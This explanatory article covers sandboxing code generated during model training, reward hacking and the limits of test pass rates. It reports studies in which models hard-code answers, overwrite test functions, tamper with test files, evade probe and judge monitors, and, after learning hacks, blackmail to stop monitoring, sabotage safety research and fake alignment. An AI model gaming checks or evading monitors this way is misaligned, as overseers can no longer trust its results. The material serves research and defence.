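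On the same public tests, at least 207 solutions passed under Judge but failed under Firejail, so a sandbox can affect the score even when the program and the tests stay the same. It might block a system call that a correct program needs, or slow the program down until it misses the time limit. Fu, Yang and colleagues mention problems with speed and compilation in general-purpose sandboxes, but don't break down these failures by cause. Even under Judge, 1,176 of the supposedly correct solutions failed, and some of those may be wrong.

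The comparison measures speed and compatibility, not security, as the developers didn't run harmful programs in either sandbox. They also didn't run the solutions without a sandbox, so the figures don't measure how much time isolation adds. They lacked the resources to try Judge in reinforcement learning, and their own training experiments used Firejail.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

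Containers combine many of these layers. Each container has its own view of the files, processes and network, and the operator can limit the total memory and processor time its processes use. Stopping a container stops all its processes, including child processes that would otherwise survive a timeout.

Programs in a container run at nearly full speed, but the container has to be set up first. Du and colleagues start a new container for each attempt by an agent. They found that setup was quick on average but occasionally very slow. To save time, their system loads parts of the container's files only when a program needs them. It also sets a separate time limit for each stage, so a slow setup doesn't use up the agent's working time.

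A container protects the machine less well if its operator gives it access to folders on the host or runs its programs with extra privileges. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. Even a carefully configured container shares the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug may be able to escape.

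This is why Chen and colleagues chose gVisor for Codex. gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does much of the work of a kernel. When a candidate makes a system call, gVisor handles it and passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. A malicious program would usually have to get past gVisor before it could attack the host. Chen and colleagues also added firewall rules that blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment.

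gVisor's extra step makes system calls slower. A program that mostly does arithmetic in memory should lose little speed, while one that opens thousands of small files can lose much more. Chen and colleagues gave no speed figures. gVisor also protects only what stays outside the container, so it won't hide an access key that the operator passes to the candidate program.

A small virtual machine isolates the candidate further by giving it its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the host, with help from the processor. If a candidate takes control of its kernel, it still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. Bugs in the hypervisor and any network connections the operator allows remain risks.

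The main overhead of using virtual machines is starting a kernel and reserving memory for each one. Operators can reduce the delay by keeping machines ready or restoring them from a saved state. For a contest program that runs for a fraction of a second, starting the machine could still take longer than the test. A harness can start fewer machines by running all of a candidate's tests in one, but then files left by one test may affect the next.

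### Checking whether a sandbox works

Since so much depends on the settings, Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 small Python tests that developers can run inside their own sandbox. Nineteen check whether a program can get information about the system and its files, and 17 check whether it can change files or their permissions. Eight test communication with the outside, such as visiting a website or sending an email. Seven cover dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

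They ran the tests on Dyff, an open platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff already combined most of the layers above: containers, an ordinary user account, resource limits, gVisor and a block on nearly all network traffic. It denied all eight kinds of outside communication and all seven dangerous operations. Programs could write only to two system folders, one for temporary files and one that mainly holds information about running processes.

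But the tests also showed that a candidate could read Dyff's environment variables, including keys and network addresses. The developers then reviewed whether the container needed them. Neither gVisor nor the network block would have revealed this mistake, because the operator had passed the variables to the container.

On a research laptop without a sandbox, the communication tests and the attempts to restart or shut down the machine succeeded. Rabin and colleagues say, based on anecdotes, that researchers sometimes run generated code directly on their laptops.

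Many of the results are indirect because, to avoid damage, the researchers often checked whether a program had permission to do something instead of letting it do it. For example, they recorded filling the disk as denied without trying it, even though programs could write temporary files. The tests cover ordinary operations and don't try to exploit bugs in the kernel or in gVisor. They can show that a setting is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that a sandbox would withstand a determined attack.

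The researchers had also asked three Code Llama models to write the tests. The models wrote at least one program with valid syntax for each kind of harm, even though one of the models was trained for safer use. Most of the programs weren't usable without changes because they lacked imports or contained placeholder values.

### Training code without a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues found that several open repositories for training models on code run the generated programs without a sandbox. They don't name the repositories or say how many they examined, so we can't tell how common this is.

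Du and colleagues compared their framework for training agents with ten others. Five of the ten support sandboxed execution, two support it partly or under certain conditions, and three (MOLT, AReaL and Agent Lightning) are listed as "not reported". The count is rough, because those three may still be able to use a sandbox and Du and colleagues were presenting a competing system. A team may also run an entire framework inside a container set up outside the framework's own code. That would protect the rest of the machine, but a candidate could still damage the training program and its files if they are in the same container.

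A sandbox may still leave the machine exposed if its default settings are loose. According to Zhang and colleagues, SandboxFusion, a tool for running generated code, allows access to the network and local files by default. They add that slow programs, large memory requests and growing files can disrupt training even when a sandbox is in place. A candidate that can't damage anything outside its sandbox may still use up the time or disk space that other candidates need.

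## How can a program earn test credit without solving the problem?

A sandbox protects the machine, but a program inside it can still score well without solving the problem. It can return the same answer for every input, repeat answers given in the problem statement, or interfere with the scoring code. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way the reward's designer didn't intend.

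### Constant answers

Take a problem that gives a list of positive whole numbers and asks whether they can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the suite has ten tests, and the right answer is YES on seven of them and NO on three. This program passes seven:

```python
print("YES")
```

Suppose a program prints YES on every input, and YES is the right answer on seven of ten tests. The program earns a fractional reward of 0.7 and an all-or-nothing reward of 0. It breaks no rule, and all ten pass/fail verdicts are accurate.

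A more serious attempt might take the numbers from largest to smallest, put each one in the group with the smaller sum, and print YES if the sums end up equal. This program never prints YES when the answer is NO, so it passes the three NO tests, but it misses some equal splits. For [3, 3, 2, 2, 2] it ends with sums of 7 and 5, although 3 + 3 = 2 + 2 + 2. If it finds an equal split in three of the seven YES tests, it earns 0.6, less than the one-line program. In a rollout group with two candidates of each kind, GRPO gives the one-line programs an advantage of +1 and the serious attempts -1.

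If a problem has only two possible answers, a program that always prints the one more common in the tests passes at least half of them. An all-or-nothing reward gives this program credit only if every test has the same answer. If coin tosses decided the answers, that would happen in about one in 500 suites of ten tests, but in half of all suites of two tests.

Test authors can reduce the credit that constant answers earn by putting many lists into each test, so that one wrong answer fails the whole test. A developer could also run the constant programs first and give a reward of 0 to any candidate that doesn't beat them, but then the serious attempt that scored 0.6 would also earn nothing.

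### Memorised answers

Suppose the problem statement shows three of the ten tests, including the list [1, 2, 5], for which the answer is NO. A program can look up that list and print YES for everything else:

```python
if numbers == [1, 2, 5]:
    print("NO")
else:
    print("YES")
```

Suppose a problem has ten tests, of which seven expect YES and three expect NO. A program that memorises one of the NO cases and prints YES for every other input passes eight tests and earns 0.8. Memorising each of the other two NO cases would add 0.1. An all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the program has memorised all three.

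Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, studied how often models hard-code an answer when a visible test is wrong. They trained models to revise their own programs, with a reward based mainly on the share of tests passed. For the evaluation, they swapped the expected answers of two visible tests in each of 184 problems, so that no correct program could pass either. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed.

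Qwen3-8B hard-coded a wrong answer in 73 revisions before reinforcement learning and in 435 afterwards. When the researchers added deliberately wrong tests to the training data, the number dropped to 15. The ordinary training data had no such tests, so the model had not been rewarded for hard-coding wrong answers. The researchers think it had learned to trust feedback because the feedback was always right during training. Some of these revisions may be closer to obedience than to cheating, because the model was told that the wrong answer was the expected one.

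### Interference with the scorer

A program that runs in the same process as the tests, or that can write to files the harness relies on, may be able to change how the harness scores it. It might replace the checking code, alter the problem or the expected answers, or make an unfinished test run look successful. Running the program in a sandbox doesn't prevent this if the tests run in the same sandbox.

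Here is what each program would earn on the ten tests:

| Program | Tests recorded as passed | Fraction | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious but incomplete attempt | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Always YES | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| One memorised NO, otherwise YES | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Successful interference | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct solution | 10 | 1 | 1 |

### An experiment with a deliberate loophole

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a study published on the Alignment Forum, researchers left such an opening on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps, with 16 candidates per problem. Passing every test earned 3 points, passing only some earned no credit, and correct formatting earned 0.5. In the prompt, they named the function that would run the tests but didn't mention that the candidate's own code could replace it.

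Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a safeguard, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of its programs failed the real tests and passed only the model's own version of them. Another 14% solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. The researchers varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the model hadn't just memorised one name. When they trained it with the loophole closed, it hacked about 0% of the time.

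They then tried to prevent the hacking with monitors that flag suspicious candidates. A penalty takes 3 points off a flagged candidate's reward, while screening leaves the candidate out of the update. One monitor was perfect because it had the results of the real tests. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The third was a judge, a second language model that reads the code. The researchers trained the model three times with each combination:

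| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | No run hacked | One run hacked |
| Judge | Protected against hacking, but weaker coding | Two runs hacked, and weaker coding |

Models trained with the perfect monitor solved more problems than the model trained without a loophole. A little hacking still got through the screening, probably because it removed only the programs that failed the real tests. Programs that solved the problem and also replaced the function stayed in the update, and GRPO rewards every part of a successful program, including the unnecessary replacement.

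Penalties failed in one run for a reason that simple arithmetic explains. The researchers had degraded the perfect monitor so that it was right only 90% of the time. A hack that it caught still earned 0.5 for formatting, and one that it missed earned 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

while an ordinary wrong program earned 0.5. So if the model couldn't solve a problem, hacking still paid better than failing. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average to -0.1, but it would also hit correct programs harder when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

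The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means requesting the unwanted behaviour during training in the hope that the model won't show it once the request is removed. Some models rarely hacked afterwards, but others had learned the behaviour almost completely.

Three runs per setup is a small number. In a follow-up with ten runs of 400 steps each, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalties from a simple probe or judge failed in most runs, as models learned to write hacks that the monitors did not detect. This is consistent with the earlier success with a probe, because that probe was trained on hacks from the same environment, while the simple probe in the follow-up was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the environment itself, it again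 suppressed hacking, but a developer can build such a probe only after seeing the hack.

Easier problems also reduced hacking. The model could initially solve about 20% of the standard problems, and every run on them without a monitor ended in hacking. Only 60% of runs ended in hacking on an easier set, where the model could initially solve 49% of the problems. Correct programs earned reward more often on the easier set, so the model probably had less to gain from the loophole.

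### Cheating learned from examples

A model can also learn to game tests before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 13, one answer is 2 × 5 + 3. The model gets one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can change both. It earns a reward of 1 if the test passes. A separate check, hidden from the model, compares its answer with the original problem, so the researchers can tell exactly which passes are fake.

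Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which the filter couldn't remove because it relied on the test results that o4-mini had faked.

Khalifa and colleagues took the models that hadn't hacked, trained them on these examples, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. At first the models almost never hacked, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 78% of the problems and hardly ever hacked.

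The training also affected ordinary programming. The researchers gave the models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests, and another model judged whether each program that passed them was a hack, such as one with hard-coded answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of hacks among these programs rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model had learned to tamper with a test file, but here it hard-coded answers instead. The increase may be somewhat misleading, because if the training made the model worse at ordinary programming, fewer genuine solutions would pass the visible tests, and hacks would make up a larger share even if the model wrote no more of them.

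### Why some models find loopholes slowly

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 exploitable verifiers. These are scoring programs that each have a different weakness, and a secure verifier is included for comparison. If an exploitable verifier accepts a program that the secure one rejects, the program may be a hack. It may also be a genuine attempt with a bug that weak tests missed, as many of the apparent hacks were.

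Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn hacking through reinforcement learning, if they learned it at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for weaknesses. That seems at odds with *Steering RL Training*, where the smaller Qwen3-4B hacked in every unprotected run. The number of loopholes may explain the difference. In *Steering RL Training*, one trick worked on every problem, so each success reinforced the same behaviour. The larger models faced 26 different weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one problem often failed on the next.

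Models also differ in how readily they exploit weaknesses they weren't trained on. EleutherAI trained two larger models on examples of 13 weaknesses and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for weaknesses, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25%, while Qwen3-32B exploited less than 5%.

Reinforcement learning may make shortcuts more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with much more reinforcement learning.

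### From hacking tests to wider misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about possible hacks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those hacks worked. In 2025, they reported that models that learned to hack the tests also began to misbehave in other ways. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with their training.

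The most reliable remedy was an inoculation prompt, which told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked, but it didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. One explanation is that the model no longer learns to see itself as breaking rules.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that a correct solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two hacks: ending the test run early and hard-coding the expected answers. After training, the researchers put the model in situations where it could, for instance, blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Misbehaviour increased only in runs where the model had learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, it stayed close to the level of models that hadn't hacked.

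The timing of the message mattered. The researchers also trained a model beforehand on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model spoke well of hacking when asked, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved even more than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Inoculation prompts may not always work either. Golechha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with other models and found no measurable benefit.

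The hacks in Jose and Stastny's experiment included hard-coded answers, but not programs that print the same answer for every input. Their results therefore don't settle whether a model that scores 0.7 with a program that always prints YES would become less trustworthy elsewhere.

### What each defence leaves open

Hidden tests remove most of the credit for memorised answers, because the model can't copy answers it hasn't seen. They don't reduce the credit for a program that always returns the same answer. The program may also find the expected answers on disk when it runs, even if the model never saw the tests.

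A harness can prevent that by sending the candidate only an input and checking the output in a separate process that the candidate can't access. This would have closed the loophole in *Steering RL Training*. It's harder to arrange for bug fixing, where tests usually call a project's functions directly and so run in the same process as the code they judge. Separating the processes doesn't catch constant or memorised answers, since these are ordinary outputs.

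When tests must be stored alongside the candidate program, the harness can make the test files read-only or restore the originals before scoring. This may not be enough. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct altered the test file in nearly all of its hacks, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct left that file alone and changed the target number in the solution file. To catch both kinds of hack, the harness needs its own copies of the problem and the tests. Khalifa and colleagues also recommend comparing files before and after a run, which reveals changes on disk but not changes to test code already loaded into memory.

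Fresh inputs for every run make a table of memorised answers useless, but they require a trusted way to find the right answers, such as a reference solution, and a good way to choose the inputs. Random lists would be a poor choice for the splitting problem, because in a long list of small random numbers, an equal split almost always exists if the total is even. A program that checks only whether the total is even would therefore pass nearly every test.

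Reviewing the code can catch all three routes, but nobody can read hundreds of thousands of programs, and automated reviewers make mistakes. The judge in *Steering RL Training* caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks, but it flagged so many legitimate programs that only about half of its verdicts were right. It is safer to have people read a sample of high-scoring programs and repair the harness when they find a trick.

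Other defences change the training and leave the loophole open. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a penalty for changes during training in how the model predicts the prompt's text. This kept hacking below 3% on three tasks, compared with up to 100% under standard training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a second reward, learned from human demonstrations. On Countdown-Code, this kept hacking minimal even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. The paper cautions that the method won't always prevent hacking, and it depends on mostly good demonstrations.

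### Does partial credit encourage hacking?

A program that returns constant or memorised answers earns credit in more cases under fractional scoring than under an all-or-nothing reward. Fractional scoring also rewards small steps, so a model can earn credit for memorising one answer long before it has memorised them all.

Partial credit could have the opposite effect when a program interferes with the scorer. Suppose one of four candidates fakes a full pass, and the other three are honest programs with pass rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Under GRPO, an all-or-nothing reward gives the fake an advantage of +1.73 and each honest program -0.58. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, the fake gets +1.24 and the honest program at 0.8 gets +0.58. Training still favours the fake most, but less strongly, and now favours one of the honest programs too. If the honest programs tie, though,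 both rewards give the same advantages.

There is little experimental evidence that partial credit causes harm. *Steering RL Training* shows that hacking can become dominant without any partial credit. *Agnostics* comes closest to showing harm from partial credit, but its models learned to exploit a 0.2 reward for running without an error, which was the same whether a program passed some tests or none.

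*MONA* (2025) used the fraction of tests passed to reward a model that wrote the tests first and then the program. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit this setup. An all-or-nothing reward could have had the same problem, since a model that writes its own tests can make them all easy. Chen, Chen and colleagues saw hard-coding increase sixfold after training with a reward based on the pass rate, but they didn't train a comparison model with an all-or-nothing reward.

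Wong and colleagues tried making rewards less sparse in an environment with a known loophole, and the results were unclear. Until someone runs a larger comparison, developers can at least measure how much credit their own tests give to programs that don't solve the problem. Before training, they can run every test suite on a few programs that always return the same value and on one that looks up the visible answers in a table, then record the scores.

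## What does a pass rate prove about a program?

A program can pass every test and still be wrong, even when it is an honest attempt and the harness scores it accurately. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. The maximum-subarray problem also has too many possible inputs to test. There are about 10<sup>23</sup> lists of ten whole numbers between -100 and 100, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more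 than three million years.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses two exceptions to the claim in its title. If a function has only a few possible inputs, such as the seven days of the week, a developer can test them all. Tests can also show that a program has no bugs on the inputs they contain, provided that it behaves the same way every time.

A pass rate of 0.9 on ten tests means the program gave an accepted answer for nine inputs and not for the tenth. If the checker is right, that one failure proves the program wrong, while ten passes would prove only that it answers those ten inputs correctly. Any claim about other inputs needs an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones.

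### If the tests were a random sample

One possible assumption is that each test is an independent random draw from the inputs the program will meet in real use. Suppose the program fails on a share *f* of those inputs. The probability that it passes all *n* tests is then (1 - *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *f* is large, a long run of passes is unlikely, so the passes count as evidence that *f* is small. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *f* that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is

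$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

HumanEval has about eight tests per problem and APPS about 21. Even if those tests were a random sample of possible inputs, a program that passed all of them on a typical HumanEval problem could still fail on nearly a third of its inputs.

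When a program passes all ten tests, statisticians say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 26% of the time. This means that a program that fails at least 26% of the time would pass all ten tests no more than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a program with ten passes has a 95% chance of failing less than 26% of the time.

For long runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes twice as many tests. To claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, a developer needs 2,995 passes with no failures.

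Partial scores are just as imprecise. If a program passes eight of ten random tests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If a second program passes nine, the one-test difference is too small to show that the second program would fail less often in use.

The bound uses only the test results. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that also include prior assumptions about how likely the software is to fail. For example, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before testing, the expected failure rate after *n* passes is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 8% after ten. This is lower than the 26% bound because it is an average, while the bound marks a pessimistic case.

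Neither figure holds if someone picked the program because it passed. Out of 100 programs that each fail on 26% of inputs, about five would pass all ten random tests by luck, and a person who keeps only programs with perfect scores would keep those five.

### Why real tests aren't a random sample

Test writers usually choose inputs by hand, including some they expect to cause trouble, such as the longest list allowed. They rarely take inputs from real use, and a contest problem may have no real use to take them from. A program may therefore do worse on the tests than on ordinary inputs.

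Other habits make a pass rate less informative. *Beyond Binary* found that many suites consist mostly of easy tests, so a high pass rate may be weak evidence of how a program handles harder inputs. Test writers also write several tests for the same behaviour. If ten tests are five pairs that always pass or fail together, ten passes provide only as much information as five, and the bound rises from 26% to 45%.

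Even the number of tests is partly arbitrary. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, cite evidence that developers who wanted to expose a bug were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. They also explain why automated tools don't produce independent tests. Randoop, for example, builds longer tests out of earlier ones that worked.

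Hand-picked tests are sometimes better than random ones, though. The single test [-3, -1] exposes the bug in the maximum-subarray function, which fails when every number is negative. If someone instead tests it on random lists of ten numbers between -100 and 100, only about one list in 1,100 is all negative, so a hundred random tests would miss the bug about 91% of the time. The bound would still be true, because the function fails on fewer than 3% of these random lists. But someone who used the function on a company's daily losses, recorded as negative numbers, would get a wrong answer every time.

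Hamlet and Taylor (1990) studied this trade-off with theoretical models in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. In partition testing, a tester divides the possible inputs into groups by some rule and tests each group. In general, they found that this had surprisingly little value compared with random sampling. It did better when the tester based narrow groups on expected failures and failures in those groups were likely. A group for all-negative lists would be an example, but the tester has to think of including it.

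### What coverage measures

People also often assume that tests are good if they exercise the whole program. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Many studies instead report statement coverage, which is nearly the same. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests trigger. If a program has an `if` with no `else`, one test that meets the condition can execute every line, but full branch coverage also needs a test that doesn't meet it.

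Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't reveal a fault in code that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. The single test [2, -1, 3] executes every line of the buggy maximum-subarray function. It also gives full branch coverage, because the loop's only decision is whether to continue or stop, and both happen. The function correctly returns 4, so it has complete coverage and a pass rate of 1 despite the bug.

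Coverage records that the line `best = 0` ran, but not whether 0 was the right value. A test that runs the function without checking its output also has the same coverage as one that checks it.

### What a mutation score adds

A mutation score measures how often a test suite fails when the code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a plus sign turned into a minus. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

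To correct the maximum-subarray function, it is enough to start `best` at `numbers[0]`. Here are four mutants of the corrected version and their results on two tests:

| Change | Output for [2, -1, 3] (correct: 4) | Output for [-3, -1] (correct: -1) |
|---|---|---|
| `best` starts at 0 | 4 | **0** |
| `current + x` becomes `current - x` | **3** | **4** |
| `current` starts at 1 | **5** | -1 |
| `current` starts at -1 | 4 | -1 |

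The last mutant gives the right answer for every non-empty list, because the first number always replaces the starting value. No test can kill this kind of mutant, called an equivalent mutant, so it shouldn't count. The first test kills two of the other three, for a mutation score of 67%. The one it misses is the original buggy function. Adding a test with [-3, -1] kills it and raises the score to 100%.

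Mutation scores can reveal weaknesses in tests that coverage misses. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025), Huang, Zhang and colleagues had 12 language models write tests for Python programs. On TestEval, a benchmark of 210 LeetCode programs, the tests covered 92% of statements on average but killed only 50% of mutants. On 3,909 more complex functions from real projects, average coverage was only 45% and the mutation score was 40%.

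A mutation score depends on which mutants the tool makes. The tool makes each one by adding a small error to a working program, whereas a model may misread the problem or choose an unsuitable algorithm. The method also needs a working program to start from, so the score describes the test suite rather than the candidate program.

### Does coverage predict which suites find faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied this question in five large Java programs. They made 31,000 test suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests. Suite sizes were 3, 10, 30 and so on up to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 suites of each size per program. For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

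When the researchers compared only test suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was low to moderate. They measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Before they controlled for size, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, but larger suites usually have higher coverage and also kill more mutants. Controlling for size lowered τ from at least 0.80 to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. The researchers concluded that coverage helps developers find untested code but makes a poor target.

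Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, later criticised this design, which holds the size of the test suite fixed. Coverage and size usually rise together, so fixing size necessarily weakens the link between coverage and fault detection, without showing which of the two was responsible for finding the faults. Also, developers write tests to check a feature, reproduce a bug or cover more code, not to reach a certain number.

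Studies that use the same design to predict whether a suite finds one real bug have another problem, according to the critique. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests revealed the bug. About 91% of suites made from a random tenth of the 6,068 tests include at least one of those 23 and so find the bug. Because so few suites miss it, the correlation can't exceed about 0.56, however good the measure is. A low correlation may therefore reflect this limit rather than a poor measure.

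Some evidence also suggests that mutants are a reasonable stand-in for real bugs. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues report that *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 real bugs and found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and finding bugs, stronger than the correlation for statement coverage.

### Coverage of tests written by models

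All of that work predates tests written by language models. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They used 11 models and ran some both with and without extended reasoning, for 13 settings in all. The test suites covered 318 Java methods with known bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the fixed version of each method and another from the buggy version, which gave 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests.

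A suite counted as finding the bug if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. For suites written from fixed code, the researchers averaged the results for each model setting and compared the 13 averages. The table gives the correlation with the share of bugs found, first for complete suites and then for suites cut to the same number of tests:

| Measure | All tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
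|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Models whose tests covered more branches or killed more mutants also found more real bugs, and suite size explained little of this. The exact values are uncertain because there are only 13 data points, but branch coverage and mutation scores gave similar results for most suite sizes.

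Zhao and colleagues found that, among suites from a single model, the correlation between coverage and bugs detected was typically below 0.2. Coverage may therefore help someone choose a model to write tests, but it is little help in deciding which of that model's suites to trust. Because these comparisons mix suites for different methods, and some bugs are harder to find than others, we can't infer from them whether adding coverage to a suite for a given method would improve it.

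Coverage was even less useful for suites written from buggy code, where it correlated only weakly with finding the bug in every comparison, including the one between models. Developers can face this problem when they ask a model to write tests for a program that may be wrong. The model can mistake the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour, and the resulting tests may execute every line and pass despite the fault.

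### Which cases model-written tests miss

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, looked for the kinds of cases that such tests leave out. They had four models each write tests for 895 complex Java functions using four prompting methods, which produced 14,320 test files. They analysed the 10,329 files that ran successfully and contained real tests.

The researchers listed the unusual input values that each parameter's type allows and counted how many the tests tried. The tests included both values of a true-or-false parameter in more than 93% of cases, but an empty text or list in only 38.8%, a missing value (`null` in Java) in 34.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. They tended to use values that the code itself suggests. Leaving out an all-negative list is a similar omission, although the researchers' categories for a list included only missing and empty ones.

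One study of control flow changed one part of a function at a time and recorded whether the tests detected the change. They did so only 10% of the time when an error-handling block was emptied, and 31% of the time for the default case in a list of alternatives. A test reaches such code only if it causes the error or supplies a value that no other alternative handles.

The researchers also changed the results that functions returned. The tests caught about 90% of changes to true-or-false results, 71% of changes to collections, and 33% of changes that replaced some of a returned object's contents with default values. Many tests check that an object exists without closely checking its contents.

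Some of these gaps may be harmless, because the researchers derived their list from the code, not from a separate specification. A function may not be required to accept a missing value, for instance. Their analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs, so the tests may have tried more unusual values than the figures show. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how many real bugs the tests would miss because of these gaps. Still, negative and empty inputs were also among the most neglected in a separate set of 700 simpler functions, so the complexity of the code doesn't fully explain the pattern.

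### How much trust does a full pass earn?

Coverage and mutation scores describe the suite, but someone who has a full pass wants to know whether this program is correct. That depends on how often the suite accepts wrong programs and also on how many of the model's programs were correct to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{full pass}) = \frac{c\,a}{c\,a + (1-c)\,b}$$

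Here *c* is the share of candidates that are correct, *a* is the share of correct candidates that the suite accepts, and *b* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct, and that all the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones pass every test. Then 300 correct programs and 70 wrong ones pass, so about 81% of the passing programs (300 of 370) are correct.

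On a harder problem, perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 candidates are correct. The same suite accepts those 50 and 95 wrong ones, so only 34% of the programs that pass are correct. The suite still accepts 10% of wrong programs, but more of the candidates are now wrong. For 81% of passing programs to be correct on the harder problem, the suite would have to accept only about 1.2% of wrong programs.

A full pass is least trustworthy on the problems that are hardest for a model, unless those problems have better tests. A benchmark score doesn't reflect this, because it counts every full pass equally.

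If the suite also rejects some correct programs, a failure no longer proves that a program is wrong. Suppose it rejects 20% of correct programs. In the first example, it would accept 240 correct programs and 70 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted programs would be correct. It would reject 690 programs, of which 60, or 9%, would be correct.

A mutation score doesn't determine *b*. A suite that misses 10% of mutants may accept more or fewer than 10% of a model's wrong programs, because the model's mistakes differ from the planted ones. Estimating *b* requires checking a sample of accepted programs by hand or running them on a much stronger suite.

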